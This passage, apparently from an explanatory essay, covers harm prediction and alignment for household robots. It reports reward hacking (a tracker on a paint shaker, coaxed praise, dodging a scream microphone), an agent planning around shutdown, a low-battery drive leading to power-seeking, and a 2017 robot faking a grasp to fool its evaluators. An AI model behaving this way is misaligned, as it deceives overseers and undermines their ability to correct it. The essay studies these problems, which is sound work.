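$$P(y \mid L) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid L)$$

Suppose a user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all of the robot's plans put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model assigns a high probability to the right-hand hole. If it first assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, it also assigns 10% to "none of these plans". The robot then keeps the options that pass a threshold set on 80 earlier examples. If more than one option remains, it asks a question. If only "none of these plans" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls. Asking questions raised success on vague instructions by another 15 points.

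The researchers set the method's statistical guarantee at 85%, but the guarantee depends on the sentences describing the outcomes accurately. It therefore covers cases where the robot misunderstands people, but not cases where it fails to predict a spill.

A vision-language model can also be used to detect danger without any world model. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) used three such models to sort 34,912 moments from recordings of mobile robots, many of them among pedestrians, into safe, potentially unsafe and unsafe. Qwen was the best at sorting, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups, so recognising danger and predicting it are apparently somewhat different skills.

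### Learning from a gasp

Labels and instructions require someone to think of the harm beforehand. A model could also learn that hot coffee is harmful by seeing a child flinch from it, even if nobody had planned to teach it that.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward), want AI to learn much more from signals like this. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that today's AI relies too heavily on people who judge an action before anyone knows its result. An expert can rate a cake recipe, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. They want rewards to come from consequences, including people's own reports of how tired they are or how much a headache hurts.

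Silver and Sutton sketch a system with two levels. At the lower level, an agent pursues measurable signals, such as a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how much each signal counts. A world model predicts how the signals will change and what the user will say next. Silver and Sutton expect that the agent could notice when it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. They say people could correct a wrong reward step by step, as people do with each other's goals, but that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

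Toddlers learn that hitting hurts partly from how people react, and small experiments suggest that machines can also learn from people's reactions. In 2020, Yuchen Cui and colleagues filmed people's faces while they watched a computer agent play a simple driving game badly. A neural network learned to estimate from the faces how well the game was going. It could rank the kinds of event in the game from good to bad, and it gave useful judgements of a robot arm's movements, which it had not been trained on. These results are encouraging, but watching a game is very different from being near a robot carrying a hot drink.

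People react to a harm only after it happens, as when someone screams after being scalded. A robot might learn to predict reactions to serious harms from reactions to milder ones, as a child learns from a parent's gasp. But some harms produce no reaction at the time. If the robot puts a cracked mug back in the cupboard, nobody will flinch until it breaks in someone's hand. Reactions can also mislead, since a small child may shriek with joy when coffee runs off the edge of a table.

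The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent can raise any measured signal without improving the thing it was meant to measure. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts praise, the agent can pressure people into praising it. Using feedback to choose among a hundred signals doesn't help if a strong planner could exploit every combination of them.

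Byrnes also distinguishes knowing that someone is suffering from caring about it. If you watch a man queue for ice cream, you learn that queuing gets him ice cream, but this gives you no reason to queue unless you like ice cream too. Similarly, an agent can predict distress accurately without having any reason to prevent it. Most people have innate drives that make another person's pain unpleasant to them, but Byrnes says nobody, including him, knows how to write such a drive as a reward function.

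The two sides partly agree. Silver, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, says he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes accepts that engineers can now watch an agent misbehave, switch it off and fix the reward, and that this will keep working for some time. They disagree about what will happen when agents get much better at planning. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice problems and correct the reward before the problems become serious, while Byrnes expects a capable enough agent to treat being switched off as an obstacle and plan around it.

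The coffee robot is far from that stage, but it could still exploit a signal in a small way. For example, if it gets a penalty for each scream a microphone picks up, it could improve its score by taking the coffee to a room without one.

### Costs written in advance

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* puts $J$ in a fixed part of the machine called the intrinsic cost, which takes the present state or a predicted one and outputs a single number for the agent's "discomfort". The planner searches for actions that keep this number low over the long run, helped by a trainable critic that estimates future costs. LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, extreme heat and a low battery, along with social terms such as pleasure when nearby people are happy and displeasure when they are in pain. He wants this part to be unable to learn, so that the machine's behaviour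 can't drift. He has since described fixed terms like these as guardrails, and argues that a machine built this way is controllable because it can only pursue the objectives people gave it.

Simple fixed rules work when the predictions are good enough. In Bolla's simulations, a run was unsafe if the robot moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, tilted a carried object too far, or hit itself. Bolla built a filter that tested each movement in an exact copy of the simulation before the robot made it. On a set of longer tasks, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 70.5% to 94.0% but lowered task success from 88% to 83%. Much of the improvement in safety came from two prepared escape movements that lifted the arm out of the way.

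Much of the improvement depended on the copy being exact. On another set of tasks, putting the objects typically 3 millimetres from their true positions removed 70% of the improvement. A video model, Cosmos Policy, predicted where disturbed objects would go with a typical error of 6.5 millimetres, slightly worse than the 5.8 millimetres from assuming they wouldn't move.

These rules also reflect what is easy to write down. They forbid nudging a napkin by 6 millimetres but allow nudging a mug at the very edge of the table by 4 millimetres. They also apply the same 200-newton limit to a wooden block and a toddler's fingers.

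A programmer can write a rule for force because a sensor measures it, but no sensor measures happiness. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes how engineers might build the social terms of the cost function. People would rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, and a neural network would learn to copy the ratings. The engineers would then freeze the network and use it for those terms. This fixed cost function would be another classifier trained on labels. Freezing it would stop it from getting worse but would also preserve its mistakes.

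The planner would then search for whatever the classifier scores highest, including outcomes it scores highly by mistake. Byrnes imagines one machine that keeps people on a heroin drip while they constantly thank it, and another that edits films of happy faces until some odd texture scores higher than any real person. The Doom controller exploited its world model's mistakes in a similar way. LeCun's critic is a second source of such errors, because it has to estimate costs for plans unlike any it was trained on.

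Some of the other ingredients could work against people directly. A machine that finds a low battery unpleasant has a reason to secure its own power supply, and one that enjoys novelty has a reason to avoid anyone who might keep it from exploring. Removing curiosity might not be an option, because the machine may need it to learn its world model in the first place. (A curious toddler has much the same conflict with a parent who wants a tidy kitchen, but is easier to pick up.)

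These are thought experiments, and LeCun's paper was an early outline. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, an online reply, suggests changes to the architecture that might deal with the objections. But the objection about human feelings doesn't depend on extreme cases. Anyone who wants a robot to avoid causing pain has to say how it will detect pain, and LeCun's paper covers this in only a few phrases.

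### A predictor with no goals

If an agent might exploit its own measure of harm, one response is to have a system that has no goals measure harm instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It takes no actions in the world, but when given a question and some context, it estimates the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen.

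To use it as a guardrail, an engineer would have it estimate the probability of harm for each action that a separate agent proposes, and block the action if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation}, \text{action}) > \epsilon$$

This works much like a latent safety filter, but it can cover any harm someone can describe. The predictor also isn't rewarded for how events turn out, so it has no incentive to favour rollouts with fewer recorded screams. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, and to be able to predict the behaviour of deceptive agents without being deceptive itself.

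The limit $\epsilon$ has to be strict. If a kitchen robot carries out 500 actions a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone, it will hurt someone about every 20 days.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody could turn the predictor into an agent just by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action and reporting the result back to it. The separation between predicting and acting therefore depends on the people who run the system as well as on its design.

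The proposal also shifts the problem of meaning to the predictor, which has to connect the word "harm" to something in its representation of the kitchen. It might learn the word's meaning from human text, as language models have, but it would still have to match the idea of a burn with the right physical states. There are two older arguments for why that match could fail.

### The father's mug

In 2020, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described what he called the pointers problem. He argued that people's values concern things in their own model of the world, such as friends, promises and homes, and not directly sensor readings or arrangements of atoms. A machine may predict the world very well with a model that contains no counterpart for those things.

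Suppose a woman keeps a mug that belonged to her late father. While she is out, the robot breaks it, sweeps up the pieces and replaces it with an identical one. Every later picture of the kitchen looks the same as it would have if the mug had not been broken. If she labels the pictures, she will mark them as fine, even though she has lost something she cared about, whether or not she ever finds out.

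Her model of the kitchen includes a fact that the robot's may lack, namely which mug this is. Write $h$ for the things in her model and $u(h)$ for how much she values them. The robot works with its own latent state $z$, so it can use her values only if there is a translation $m$:

$$U = u(h), \qquad h = m(z)$$

If the latent state contains the mug's history in some form, enough examples might teach the model the translation. But if the latent state is the same for both mugs, no number of her examples will make the translation distinguish them. Engineers could make the robot keep track of individual objects, but they would first have to know that this mattered. The theorems about capable agents don't help here, because they guarantee only knowledge that bears on the agent's goals. They would cover the mug's history only if one of those goals already depended on it.

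The problem can be worse than a missing variable. If the woman believes that the mug brings her luck, there is nothing in the kitchen for $m$ to detect, and it isn't clear what a robot that respected her values should protect. Physical injury is easier, since skin and heat exist whatever anyone believes, but the physical facts alone still don't determine how much an outcome matters. A hot compress that a patient asked for and a hot spoon that a bully holds to someone's arm might warm the skin by the same amount.

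### A spill behind the arm

Even if the latent state contains the right fact, people still need a way to read it out. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described how this could go wrong and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge.

Researchers could train a readout to answer "Did the coffee spill?" using answers from people who watch camera clips. At least two readouts would fit those answers. One translates the latent state to report whether coffee spilled, while the other predicts what a person who watched the clip would say.

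| Clip | What happened | Person's answer | Readout that translates | Readout that predicts the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug stays upright in view | No spill | No | No | No |
| Mug tips over in view | Spill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mug tips over behind the robot's arm | Spill | No | Yes | No |

The first two rows don't distinguish the two readouts. If the training data include the third kind of clip, the problem gets worse, because the labels mark the honest answer as a mistake. More clips from the same camera, labelled by the same people, would only strengthen the wrong readout. A planner that searches for actions that get a "No" would then rate tipping the mug behind its arm as highly as not tipping it.

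Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a diamond in a guarded vault, where a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. They considered many training methods and described a way each could fail. These failures were worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary training would produce the wrong readout.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This worked well for grasping, but only because they had noticed that the robot wasn't holding the object.

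Some evidence also suggests that the right answer can be recovered from a model that gives a wrong one. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. Simple probes fitted to questions without Bob still recovered most of the correct answers from the models' internal states. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew all the right answers. If a robot's internal state recorded a spill that nobody saw, they would have had no known answer to check the probe against.

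### Do good predictors end up with human concepts?

Both difficulties would shrink if any system that predicts the world well ends up dividing it in roughly the way people do. The idea of a cup is useful because a cup's parts move together, so you can infer where the rest is from the position of the handle. A machine that never used this regularity would waste computation on every prediction. Wentworth himself has developed this reply, which is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is right, the translation from $z$ to $h$ might be simple for many things people care about, and a few labels could be enough to find it.

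In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues collected evidence that models converge on similar representations. They compared 78 vision models and found that those which solved more tasks represented images more alike. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, although one kind learns from text and the other from pictures. They measured similarity by finding an item's ten nearest neighbours inside each model and counting how many the two models shared. The highest score between language and vision models was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, and the researchers left open whether this is strong or weak agreement. People also chose the pictures and wrote the text, so some of the agreement may come from the data's human origin, an advantage that a robot learning from its own play wouldn't have.

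Chess provides a cleaner test, because AlphaZero learned it entirely by playing against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could read many human chess concepts from its internal states, such as whether a player is in check or faces a threat of checkmate. It is encouraging that play produced human concepts, even one of danger, without human examples. But AlphaZero's reward depended on checkmate, so training favored learning what leads to it. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported finding ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human games. Four grandmasters learned from examples of these ideas and got better at solving related positions.

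The evidence from world models is also mixed. A linear probe can read a block's position from LeWorldModel's latent state. FOREWARN's language model learned to describe latent states fairly accurately from a few hundred recorded attempts per task, which would be hard if those states had nothing in common with human descriptions. But the maze model that Mootz and colleagues tested had lost information about an obstacle in plain view, even though an obstacle is a very natural concept.

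Convergence therefore seems most likely for things a model must track to make predictions, such as objects and their movements. These include scalds if the robot can sense heat and its data include people reacting to being burned. Prediction alone seems much less likely to lead a robot that has only moved blocks and cups to the idea of a father's mug, or of a touch that somebody agreed to.
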